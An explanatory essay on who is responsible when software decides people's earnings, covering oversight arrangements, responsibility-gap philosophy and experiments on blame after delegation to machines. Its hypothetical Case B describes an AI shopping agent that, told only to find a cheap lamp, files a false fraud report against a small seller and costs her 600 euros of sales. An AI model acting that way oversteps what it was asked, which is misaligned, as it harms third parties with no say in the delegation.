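# Human oversight and accountability of automated decisions that affect other people's earnings

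## Who is involved when a machine decides what someone else earns?

Employers, online platforms and public agencies use software to work out what people earn. A program adds up a warehouse worker's hours, sets a taxi fare, ranks a shop in search results, or calculates a benefit from last year's income. Earnings here include wages, bonuses, platform income, sales income and income-based benefits. When a program gets these earnings wrong, the person who loses money often had no part in choosing the program and may not know it exists.

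Lawmakers have responded with two ideas, human oversight and accountability. Human oversight means that a person can review, change or stop a machine's decision, before or after it takes effect. Accountability means that someone has to explain their conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), a law on work through apps, lists both among its aims, but neither idea determines who should bear the loss.

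Software that manages workers is now common. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. The tools most closely tied to pay are rarer. Across the six countries, 23% of firms had software for rewarding good work and 14% had software for sanctioning poor work. The figures are lower when workers are counted instead of firms. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), 24% of EU workers get their schedules from an algorithm, and automatic rewarding is much less common. Algorithms do more on platforms. Simet and Bacciarelli's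 *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) says about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and describes companies such as Uber and Deliveroo using algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and fire people. In a survey of almost 4,000 online platform workers for Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), between 20% and 27% said they worked through platforms that suspend or terminate people immediately when their work falls below a threshold. All but four EU governments missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to write the EU's Platform Work Directive into national law, as Stawiska reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026).

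### Two cases

In Case A, a delivery firm buys software to calculate monthly bonuses. Couriers who complete at least 900 deliveries in a month get 600 euros. One courier completes 912, but the software fails to import twenty of his scans, so it counts 892 and gives him no bonus. A supervisor approves the list of 140 names, and the courier is paid 600 euros too little.

The firm is the delegator, the person or organisation that chooses to let a machine make or prepare a decision. The bonus software is the machine, which can be anything from a fixed formula to an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, without asking permission at each step). Nothing in Case A requires artificial intelligence, and the OECD and the Joint Research Centre both count simple rule-based tools in their figures. The company that sold the software is the maker. The supervisor is the overseer, the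 human whose job is to check, correct or stop the machine's decisions. The courier is the affected person, whose earnings the decision changed and who had no say in the delegation. The maker and delegator correspond roughly to the "provider" and "deployer" in the EU's AI Act.

In Case B, a shopper tells an AI agent to find a cheap lamp on an online marketplace and to deal with whatever comes up. The agent mistakes a small seller's low price for a sign of fraud and reports her. The marketplace hides her listings while it investigates, and she loses 600 euros of sales. The shopper never buys anything from her.

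Here the shopper is the delegator and an AI company is the maker. No one appointed an overseer, so the job falls to the shopper by default. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), this is common in consumer products, where the company discloses that its system can make mistakes and recommends that users check its output. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a case similar to Case B. A research-group leader lets an AI agent handle her correspondence, dozens of items an hour, and doesn't notice that its pattern of declined meetings is cutting a student off from supervision. Like the seller, the student never agreed to the arrangement. The group leader could have caught the pattern by approving every message herself, but then she would have had little reason to use an agent.

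The sums in the two cases are equal, but the legal relationships differ. The courier has a contract with the delegator, while the seller has one with the marketplace and none with the shopper. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) points out that contractual duties run only between the parties to the contract, with very limited exceptions. Businesses are still negotiating the rules for agents that shop on someone's behalf, and a one-person lamp shop is unlikely to take part. One interviewee said in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming no one is ready for them* (2026), "Liability is wide open right now and being negotiated company to company".

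### What is peculiar about lost earnings

A pay error can pass unnoticed, unlike the crashes and misdiagnoses that most writing on responsibility for machines starts from. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) follows the data through four steps. Devices and apps record events such as clock-ins; payroll systems combine the records; configured rules turn them into time edits, deductions and eligibility flags; and the result comes out as pay. In Case A the error enters at the second step, but the courier sees only the fourth, a payslip with no bonus and no explanation. Unless he kept his own count of deliveries, he can't check the firm's figure, and he may conclude that he had a slow month. This is why the Federation wants regulators to look beyond the paycheck to what it calls the decision trail: which data went in, which rule applied, what changed,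 and who made or approved the change.

The sums are also often small and spread across many people. If a timekeeping rule wrongly trims ten minutes from each shift, a worker earning 15 euros an hour loses 2.50 euros per shift, which hardly anyone would try to recover. Over 220 shifts the loss comes to 550 euros, and across 2,000 workers it comes to 1.1 million euros a year. No single worker has much reason to hire a lawyer, though the total would justify legal action. Baum and colleagues see the same pattern in AI agents generally, which take many small actions whose combined effect can be severe even when the stakes of each are low.

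However, lost money can be repaid, whereas a broken leg can't be undone. If the courier complains within the week, the firm can add 600 euros to the next payment and little harm remains. Later repayment undoes less of the harm, since rent falls due and overdrafts cost money in the meantime. Repayment also works less well in Case B. Anyone can calculate the courier's loss exactly from the scans, but the seller's loss has to be estimated because it depends on what strangers would have bought while her listings were hidden, and her customers have since bought their lamps elsewhere.

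In Case A, the firm keeps the missing 600 euros. It is best placed to find the mistake but gains, at least in the short run, from not finding it. The shopper in Case B gains nothing from the false report and has no particular reason to learn that it was false.

### When a person can step in

The overseer's role depends on what happens if they do nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish gates from switches. If the payroll system waits for a supervisor's signature before paying couriers their bonuses, she is a gate, approving the decision before it takes effect. If the bonuses go out on the 28th of the month unless she halts them, she is a switch, monitoring the system with the power to stop it. An influential scale of automation places the two at neighbouring levels. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it gives the human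 a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux think the scale overlooks the important break, because the person's causal role changes in kind between those two levels.

Review after a complaint is different because the affected person has to start it. The courier notices the shortfall and writes to the firm, and someone recounts the scans. Baum and Laux include checks after the event, such as daily logs and weekly audits, but on their account these shape future decisions and leave the past one unchanged. That limit applies less to earnings, because a reviewer who finds the twenty missing scans can get the software fixed and also pay the courier for them.

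The agent in Case B could run under any of these arrangements. It could ask the shopper before filing a report, it could announce the report and give him ten minutes to cancel it, or a person at the marketplace could review the report when the seller objects. Someone has to choose among these arrangements in advance. Baum and colleagues argue that oversight of AI agents must include writing down beforehand what the agent may do and when it must ask.

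Each arrangement has a weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and it degrades into rubber-stamping when volume rises; monitoring keeps the speed but relies on vigilance, which fades. Complaint review starts only when someone complains, which a courier who never counted his deliveries will not do. Baum and Laux do not count clicking "approve" without judging anything as oversight. In the looser, more common usage, the supervisor in Case A is an overseer because the firm gave her the job. Whether people in her position catch many errors is an empirical question.

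### Five senses of "responsible"

In the OECD survey, 28% of managers who use these tools reported unclear accountability when a decision is wrong, the most common concern. The confusion comes partly from practice and partly from wording, because "who is responsible?" can mean at least five different questions.

Asking who is responsible can mean asking who caused the loss. Under the test Porter and colleagues use, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. In Case A, the missing scans, the threshold of 900, the supervisor's approval and the firm's decision to buy the software all pass this test. Causal responsibility is therefore spread very widely and includes the machine, which can bear no other kind. Porter and colleagues exclude machines from the other kinds because no legal system recognises an AI system as a legal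 person and because a machine cannot choose to act otherwise than it does.

Blame is narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* has the example of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused it, but his ignorance puts his blameworthiness in doubt. A supervisor who signs off 140 names, with a perfectly plausible 892 beside one of them, may be in much the same position. For blame, Porter and colleagues require that the person could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care or respect. (They call this "moral accountability", which invites confusion with the political scientists' term below.)

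A person is answerable when others can rightly ask them to explain and justify what happened. Answerability comes before blame and need not lead to it. Baum and colleagues distinguish two good replies, justification and excuse. If asked why the firm trusted the software, its operations director might justify the decision by saying that she tested the software against a year of old bonus lists, that it made fewer mistakes than the clerks had, and that relying on it was no fault. Or she might offer an excuse, conceding that the firm should have compared the scans with the couriers' routes but showing that she could not reasonably have known this. If she has neither, she may be to blame. Duff (2007), in *Answering for Crime*, built a theory of criminal law on a similar distinction between being answerable to those with the standing to call one to account and being liable.

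Accountability also involves an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough to meet this definition, because no forum has to examine it. The supervisor in Case A is accountable to her manager in this sense, but the shopper in Case B has no such relationship with anyone. The seller may be entitled to an explanation from him but have nowhere to demand it, and she probably does not know who he is.

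Liability is a legal duty to pay for a loss. It can rest on a contract, on negligence (a breach of a duty of care that causes harm within the scope of that duty) or on rules that require no fault. Baum and colleagues argue that more responsibility for one party does not mean less for the others, so a delegator and a maker can each owe a full explanation. Liability differs from answerability in this respect, because a courier who is owed 600 euros is owed that amount in total, even if two parties are liable.

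In one version of Case A, each of the five falls on a different party. The software dropped the scans, so it is the nearest cause. An engineer at the maker knew about the import fault and shipped the product anyway, so the engineer is to blame. The operations director chose the system, so the courier can fairly ask the director to justify relying on it. The supervisor must account for the approved list to her manager, who can discipline her. The firm, as a legal person, promised the bonus in a contract and owes the money.

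If nobody at the maker had known of the fault and no reasonable test would have exposed it, the firm would still owe the bonus and the director would still have to answer questions, but it would be hard to name anyone who deserves the blame. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone seems to deserve blame or owe an answer but nobody meets the usual conditions. If the shopper's agent had a similarly undetectable fault, and there were no contract to rely on, nobody would obviously owe the seller the 600 euros either.

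## Can delegation to a machine leave no one answerable?

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). In one of the paper's examples, an office tower has lifts that learn from the building's traffic. One of them keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, he misses a meeting, and his absence proves expensive. The lift had adjusted its own settings while in service, so its maker could not have predicted or prevented the delay. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the maker responsible.

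With ordinary machines, Matthias says, responsibility follows the operating manual. The manual describes what the machine will do, and with that description control passes from the maker to the delegator. A man who burns down his house with a candle has only himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the fault is the manufacturer's. Nobody can write such a description for a machine that goes on learning after delivery. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

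1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The maker of a learning machine has too little of either, because the machine's behaviour depends partly on what it learned after leaving the maker.
3. The delegator also has too little, because nobody can read the machine's rules off its inner workings, and it often works too fast or on too much data for a person to supervise.
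4. A machine cannot bear blame.
5. So when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the harm they do. Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Oimann and Tollon write in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025) that the debate since then has dealt mainly with weapons and self-driving cars, and in general terms. Applying the argument to a bonus payment tests it in a different way.

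### The premises in Case A

Case A in its original form does not contain the kind of gap Matthias describes. The bonus software follows fixed rules, and Matthias holds that the programmer is always responsible for errors in such programs, because the programmer can inspect every line. Suppose instead that the maker sells a version that learns. Couriers sometimes scan a parcel twice, and the program learns from clerks' corrections which scans to delete as duplicates. At one depot it starts deleting scans made in quick succession at the same address, a rule no engineer wrote. The courier serves several blocks of flats, so the program deletes twenty of his genuine scans and reduces his count from 912 deliveries to 892.

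The premise that blame requires control and foresight seems right for the supervisor, who saw 140 plausible totals. But the relevant control can come before the harm. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, compares two intoxicated drivers who each kill someone. The driver whose drink somebody else spiked is not to blame, but the one who chose to drink is, even if he had no control when he crashed, because the danger was foreseeable. Likewise, blame for the deletion of the twenty scans depends not only on whether anyone controlled it but also on the operations director's decision, months earlier, to let a learning program delete pay records unchecked.

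Anyone, including the maker, could have predicted that the program would delete some genuine scans, even if not these twenty. Matthias rejects this kind of reply, arguing that knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost optimally is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. This seems too hasty in the case of pay. Suppose tests show that the program gets one bonus in 200 wrong. With 140 couriers a month, the firm should expect about eight wrong bonuses a year. It can't know which bonuses will be wrong, but it can recount everyone who falls just short of 900. Himmelreich, one of the philosophers whom Oimann and Tollon discuss, argues similarly that a commander who cannot control what an autonomous weapon does can still control the risk of harm. Khomkhunsorn argues more generally that partial or indirect control is enough for blame.

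The premise about the delegator is the weakest in this case. Matthias says that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons, but those reasons only make it expensive. A supervisor can't recheck some 126,000 scans a month, but she can recheck the couriers just below the bonus threshold. Matthias also says that society cannot do without learning machines, and gives planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis as examples. Society can do without them for bonus lists, which clerks used to compile.

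A smaller gap remains despite these objections. Someone who controls a risk is blameworthy for running it if it is unreasonable. If the director tested the program, found it more accurate than the clerks and arranged recounts near the threshold, the risk was reasonable, yet some couriers will still lose money through errors that nobody foresaw. These losses may just be accidents. Khomkhunsorn describes "blameless harm", such as when a careful driver hits a pedestrian who darts into the road, and says it is a mistake to look for a culprit in such cases. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, finds a gap only where people have robust intuitions that someone must be responsible. A storm therefore leaves no gap, because nobody thinks, on reflection, that it must have a culprit.

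According to Da Silva, Himmelreich tells a gap from an accident by asking whether a human who had done the same thing would be responsible. A clerk who threw away twenty delivery slips as duplicates would have been careless, because a clerk who knew the route would have realised that blocks of flats explained the closely spaced deliveries. The program made the same mistake, but a program can't be careless, and by assumption nobody else was, so the gap is hardest to deny in this case.

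### Many hands, and sometimes only three

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related problem that does not depend on learning machines, known as the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" (quoted in Da Silva). Da Silva's survey includes the example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals whose own faults were serious enough to match the disaster. Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites her for the worry that responsibility for AI agents may become so diffuse that it loses its force.

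Another of Da Silva's examples, which comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, concerns pay. A three-member committee in an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut wages to fund safety measures. The cut goes ahead only if a majority says yes on each of three issues. The votes might fall like this:

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Supports the cut overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
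| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The cut goes ahead |

Every worker loses money from a cut that every member opposed. If a worker blames any member, that member can point to a consistent voting record. The "machine" here is a voting rule simple enough to write on a card, so responsibility gaps can arise even when a machine is neither opaque nor able to learn.

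### Four gaps and a desire to punish

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish several kinds of responsibility gap in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. Matthias's problem is a culpability gap, in which something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap occurs when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. For example, the supervisor can't tell the courier why his total was 892, because the program shows her only the total.

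A public accountability gap is a similar failure in a public body, which owes explanations to a public forum. Case workers who met claimants in person used to have considerable discretion. Much of it has passed to programmers who turn legislation into software and analysts who handle the data, who often work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of contractors in some US states who could not or would not explain why systems for allocating welfare benefits had failed. Finally, an active responsibility gap exists before anything goes wrong, when the people who build or use a system don't see preventing harm as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it. One example would be a product manager at the maker who thinks only about import speed and regards couriers' pay as the client's business.

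None of these gaps requires machine learning, so they can arise even in the original form of Case A. Da Silva objects that giving them all one name invites confusion, since they have different causes and remedies. Software that explained its totals would help the courier understand his payslip, but it wouldn't give him anyone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that explainable software is not enough, but they keep the four gaps together because work on one often requires attention to the others.

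In 2016, Danaher described a "retribution gap". Drawing on psychological research, Danaher argues that people have a strong urge to punish someone for a harm. Machines will increasingly cause harms for which nobody deserves punishment, so people may punish someone who doesn't deserve it. In Case A, the obvious scapegoat is the supervisor, who signed the list. Kraaijeveld replied that these retributive intuitions are a poor guide to who deserves blame. If so, an unsatisfied urge to punish is a social danger but not evidence that no one is responsible.

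### Is it only many hands again?

Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* (2025) that AI has not created a new moral problem. *Uncovering the Gap* (2024), a conference abstract by Llorca Albareda, sets out the steps. If an AI system cannot bear responsibility, any responsibility lies with people, and the difficulty of finding the right ones is the problem of many hands. If it can bear responsibility, it should be seen as part of a responsible collective, much as some philosophers see companies. Both problems are older than AI. Llorca Albareda grants that AI adds new things to be responsible for, such as huge databases and the criteria used in training, and that it reaches further than other technologies.

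A defender of the gap can answer that many hands make blame hard to divide, but Matthias's cases may involve no blame at all. If one careful programmer writes the scan-deleting program alone and uses it to pay her only courier, no one else is involved, yet the twenty scans still vanish through a rule that she did not write and could not foresee. Da Silva also denies that the two problems always coincide, since the pay-cut committee has only three members. Llorca Albareda's reduction probably covers most real payroll systems, which combine code and data from several companies, but the lone programmer is a counterexample to the general claim.

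### Answering without being to blame

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that the trouble with AI is that too many people are responsible. The argument starts from Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be wrong to blame the driver, but he would also be wrong to say that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. The parents can demand to know what happened and what care he took, and he owes them an answer. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person has it, even if they were not at fault, when they caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

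Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that people who fail to do what they had reason to do still have a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today, for example, should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting people, so once he has hit someone, he should do the next best thing, which includes answering for it. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a conclusive argument.

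In the learning version of Case A, many people meet Kiener's condition. The loss depended on both the deleted scans and the all-or-nothing threshold. If the firm had spread the same 600 euros evenly over 900 deliveries, losing twenty scans would have cost the courier about 13 euros. So the engineers who built the program and the director who set the threshold jointly caused the loss. They and the supervisor all had an obligation to guard against underpayment. On Kiener's view, each of them is answerable for the whole 600 euros. A smaller contribution may make the duty to answer less pressing but does not remove it. Kiener excludes only those whose contribution never took effect, such as the maker of a backup system that would have lost the same scans if the first program hadn't. People who took care can give a satisfactory answer and so escape blame, whereas care is no defence under strict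 legal liability.

When many people are responsible for a machine's decision, making all of them answer for it is impractical, and picking out only a few is arbitrary. Kiener suggests that singling people out is not unjust if they volunteer to answer.

Defenders of the gap have two replies. The first is that strict answerability is not responsibility. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for what reflects their judgement, and the lorry driver's accident reflects nothing about his. The second is that an answer is no substitute for blame. Da Silva argues that it is not obvious that explanations can fill a culpability gap where people need redress. Kiener asks what blame would add once a fair practice of giving answers exists, unless the answers reveal a fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have at least a partial response, which is that people who can always excuse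 themselves have less incentive to prevent the next error, and their victims are less likely to receive compensation. That is a serious worry in Case A, where the firm keeps the money it fails to pay and could send every underpaid courier an explanation without changing anything.

Kiener's condition also depends heavily on who was obliged to guard against which risks. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI must guard against the risks normally associated with the activity. Underpayment is plainly a normal risk of running a payroll, but it is much less clear that a false fraud report is a normal risk of shopping for a lamp. If it isn't, the shopper in Case B owes the seller no answer on this ground. Even people who do owe answers can avoid giving them. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how companies use disclaimers, terms of service and design choices to push accountability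 onto other companies, users or the AI system itself.

### Do existing practices already cope?

Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the problem does not exist. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), summarises the reasoning as two possibilities. If responsibility traces back to a human, others can hold that person responsible and there is no gap. If it doesn't, and the machine isn't a fitting target either, the demand for someone to blame was never legitimate.

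P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) argues that practices such as resenting, forgiving and asking for reasons are what make people responsible. This reverses an older view, in which people are responsible because they have certain capacities, and others then recognise that they are. Such practices can adapt to new technology. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (Tigard, 2021) treats the demand for answers as one way people locate responsibility. A courier who got no bonus can ask the firm why without first having a theory of control, and the replies begin to show who should answer.

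*Find the Gap* (2024) accepts much of this. People often act without full knowledge or control, and if that cancelled responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. But it objects that Tigard doesn't clearly explain what justifies the practices. A firm might always discipline whoever signed the list, and that practice would need justifying too. *Find the Gap* looks for the justification in how the practices affect people, who become more responsible when others treat them as responsible. By that standard, the director is a better person to answer the courier's question than the supervisor, because the director can order recounts and the supervisor can't.

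Someone who believes in the gap can also reject Tigard's second possibility, that a demand with no target is illegitimate. That view assumes that legitimate demands always have a target, which is the point in dispute. The comparison with the careless clerk suggests that the courier's complaint has a basis even when nobody is an appropriate target for it.

### What the word "autonomous" hides

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) traces part of the problem to the word "autonomous". Engineers call a system autonomous when it works without a prompt at each step. Moral philosophers, following Kant, use the word for the capacity to give oneself moral law and act on principles one has thought through, which no current AI system has. When a company attributes a failure to its system's "autonomous behaviour", it seems to have explained the failure, and attention moves away from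 the people who trained the system, set its permissions and deployed it. Air Canada went further and told a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal disagreed and awarded C$812 to a passenger who had relied on the chatbot's wrong advice about fares. In the learning version of Case A, "the system autonomously removed duplicates" and "the director let a program delete pay records unchecked" describe the same event.

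This does not refute Matthias. Medsker and Virmani say that a system's actions emerge in ways that no individual fully controls, which is close to Matthias's premise about makers. But they examine the decisions that made the deletion possible rather than the deletion itself. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise attributes responsibility gaps to how people structure delegation, not to complexity. If that is right, many gaps are avoidable, and an organisation that leaves one open may be to blame. By contrast, *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that accountability is impossible under certain formally specified conditions, but it concerns collectives of people and AI agents, which are much more complex than a bonus program with one supervisor.

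### Where the disagreement is real

Some of the dispute is about words. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) points out that Sparrow is mainly concerned with who can deserve punishment, and Kiener with who must explain and justify their conduct. Both could be right about the courier, since perhaps nobody deserves punishment but several people owe him an explanation. Khomkhunsorn notes that some authors use "accountability" for what others call culpability. Matthias's 2004 article adds to the confusion by first defining a responsible person as either someone who should be able to explain herself when asked or a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment and praise, and then mostly treating moral responsibility and legal liability together. But the argument from control is about blame, and it gives no reason to think that nobody can explain the lost scans or pay for them.

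Other disagreements would remain if everyone used the same vocabulary. Matthias and Himmelreich differ over whether control of a risk is enough for blame, and Kiener and Shoemaker over whether a faultless person must answer for an accident. Oimann and Tollon think the underlying issue is Strawson's, which is whether responsibility depends on people's capacities or on our practices of blame. People who start from capacities would deny that toddlers are responsible even if most people began to blame them, because toddlers lack the necessary capacities. They will look for the same capacities in makers and delegators, and may find them missing, while people who start from practices will expect the practices to adapt. Among the seven authors they examined, Oimann and Tollon found none who started from practices and believed in the responsibility gap. Seven is a small sample, and they classified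 the authors by the language of their papers, but the pattern would explain why the two camps rarely engage with each other. The issue also affects what counts as evidence. Experiments on whom people blame when a machine errs bear directly on responsibility if practices constitute it, but show only what people think if capacities do.

### When the loss is only money

Nothing can make up for a child's death, so much of what the parents can still get is an explanation, an apology and a judgment of who is to blame. The firm can pay the courier his 600 euros, and his contract requires it to do so whether or not anyone deserves blame. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. That would be an odd response here, since the firm still has the money.

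Suppose the shopper in Case B told his agent to do whatever it liked to anyone who looked suspicious. He is plainly to blame, yet the seller may have no way of making him pay. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (2025) uses "liability gap" for cases in which existing rules on who must pay give a morally unsatisfying result, for instance because no one is liable, or because the nearest human operator is liable when someone else was responsible. The seller may face such a gap even though someone is to blame, while the courier may have a claim against someone even if no one is to blame. Settling the philosophical dispute about blame would therefore not establish whether either of them will be paid.

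Kiener's problem of abundance is also easier to handle when the question is who should pay. Singling out one party to pay is less serious than singling out one person for blame, because blame is an accusation and is unjust if undeserved, while a payer can insure against the cost or try to recover it from the others. There still has to be a reason for choosing that party. A shopper who wanted a cheap lamp would reasonably ask why he should pay the 600 euros instead of the company that made the agent.

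However, people still need answers when compensation is paid. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that deciding who pays does not establish who is responsible or how to prevent the next error, and that a company which can easily afford to pay has little incentive to change. If the scan-deleting program costs forty couriers 600 euros each and only ten complain, the firm can pay those ten promptly and explain nothing. It then spends 6,000 euros and keeps the 18,000 it owes the other thirty, who can't ask for their money until someone tells them it is missing.

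## Whom do people punish and blame when the machine errs?

Experiments can show whether people punish someone less for a harmful decision if that person delegated it to a machine. Economists measure punishment in money. One participant's decision reduces another's pay, and someone then gets the chance to take money from whoever they think deserves punishment. The measure is crude because people also take money out of spite or to even out the payments, but it doesn't rely on what people say about themselves.

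### Handing an unfair choice to another person

The usual baseline comes from an experiment without machines. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to share 20 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs. Player A could split the points equally or unfairly, with nine each for A and player B and one each for two receivers. A could also hand the choice to B, who then had to choose and who gained as much as A from the unfair split. Afterwards one receiver, picked at random, could give up a point to take up to seven from the other players.

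When A chose the unfair split himself, the receivers took an average of 4.27 points from him. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, they took 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. Delegating therefore cut A's punishment by about two-thirds, even though A could have guaranteed a fair split. After allowing for punishment, A could expect more points from delegating (5.93) than from choosing the fair split (4.80) or the unfair one (4.73). Many participants seem to have anticipated this, because 56% of As delegated when receivers could punish and only 17% did when they couldn't. When other students played ten rounds with changing partners, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and the receivers did not learn to punish it more.

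In one variant, A could get the unfair split only by delegating. That should have made his motive more obvious, but the receivers still took only 1.53 points from him after an unfair result, not significantly more than 1.31.

In a variant closer to delegating to a machine, A could leave the choice to a computerised die that everyone knew would pick the unfair split 40% of the time. Receivers took 2.98 points from an A whose die came up unfair and 4.64 from an A who chose the unfair split himself. Delegating to the die reduced A's punishment, but only about half as much as delegating to a person did. In total, receivers took about 5 points from A and B when A chose the unfair split, 5.3 when B chose it on A's behalf, and 3.7 when the die did. Delegating to a person therefore shifted punishment from A to B without reducing the total, while delegating to the die cut the total by about a quarter.

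Bartling and Fischbacher explain these patterns with a simple measure, on which a player is responsible for the unfair split to the extent that his move made it more likely. In the main version, 17% of As chose the unfair split, 56% delegated, and 40% of the Bs who got the choice were unfair. A's responsibility after delegating to an unfair B works out as follows:

- Before anyone moves, the probability of an unfair split is 0.17 + (0.56 × 0.40) = 0.394.
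- When A delegates, it rises to 0.40, an increase of 0.006.
- When B picks the unfair split, it rises to 1, an increase of 0.60.
- A's share of the total increase is 0.006 ÷ 0.606, or about 1%, and B's is about 99%.

When calculated with frequencies guessed by a separate group of participants, this measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for a measure based only on the outcome and 29% for one based on the players' intentions. The first measure ignores chance, so a player A who makes unfairness more likely by delegating to a die bears all the responsibility for it.

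In Case A, the measure depends on whether replacing the clerks with software made underpayment more likely. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did, the operations director reduced the risk, and on this measure she bears no responsibility for the courier's missing 600 euros. The receivers in Zurich were harsher, taking 1.31 points from As whose share of responsibility was close to zero. But their situation differed from the courier's because B, unlike payroll software, chose the unfair split on purpose and profited from it.

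### Handing a puzzle to a machine

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, replaced the selfish choice with a task that anyone could get wrong. Two of them had worked on an earlier experiment in which people were reluctant to let an algorithm do a task that affected someone else's pay, possibly because they feared blame. They gave 149 participants at a German university five minutes to solve ten pattern puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count. The agent was another participant for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The computer picked one of the ten answers at random, and a third person received extra money if it was correct.

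Participants got 4.2 out of ten puzzles wrong on average. Feier and colleagues programmed the algorithm to make mistakes as often as the people in the room did and showed participants a chart of the errors before the decision, so nobody could justify delegating to the machine by saying it was better than a person.

The third person was in much the same position as the courier, because someone else had decided who or what would do the work that determined their pay. They could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, or 4 euros, apparently at no cost to themselves. They named an amount for each possible situation before learning what had happened. The averages, in units, were:

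| Result and type of agent | Own work counted | Agent's work counted | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, human agent | 20.28 | 20.94 | 0.66 | 0.720 |
| Correct answer, machine agent | 23.78 | 27.00 | 3.22 | 0.106 |
| Wrong answer, human agent | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 | 0.559 |
| Wrong answer, machine agent | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 | 0.041 |

(A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.)

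Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than by delegating to other people. After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to a machine were treated significantly better than those who had relied on their own work, while people who had delegated to another person were not. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than it sounds, for several reasons.

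All the averages are positive, so people who had just lost money through a wrong answer still added to the decision-maker's pay on average. Some of them must have deducted money, because the amounts varied too widely for everyone to have given a reward. But the typical delegator whose machine failed received a larger reward, about 1.30 euros instead of 0.85, rather than avoiding a fine.

A significant result in one group and an insignificant result in the other do not show that the groups differ. That depends on the gap between the two differences, 4.43 and 0.97, which is about 3.5 units, or 0.35 euros. Feier and colleagues report no test of this gap, but their p-values allow a rough one. They imply standard errors of about 2.1 and 1.7 units for the two differences, and hence about 2.7 for the gap. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The 95% confidence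 interval runs from roughly −2 to +9 units, so the machine may have given no extra protection, or protection worth as much as about 0.90 euros. Feier and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference within each group, and detecting a difference between groups takes more people.

The results for correct answers also raise doubt about whether participants excused delegators for the machine's failures. Delegators with a machine earned 3.22 units more than people who relied on their own work when the machine was right, and 4.43 units more when it was wrong. The averages would look much like this if participants in the machine group slightly favored delegation to it, whatever the result.

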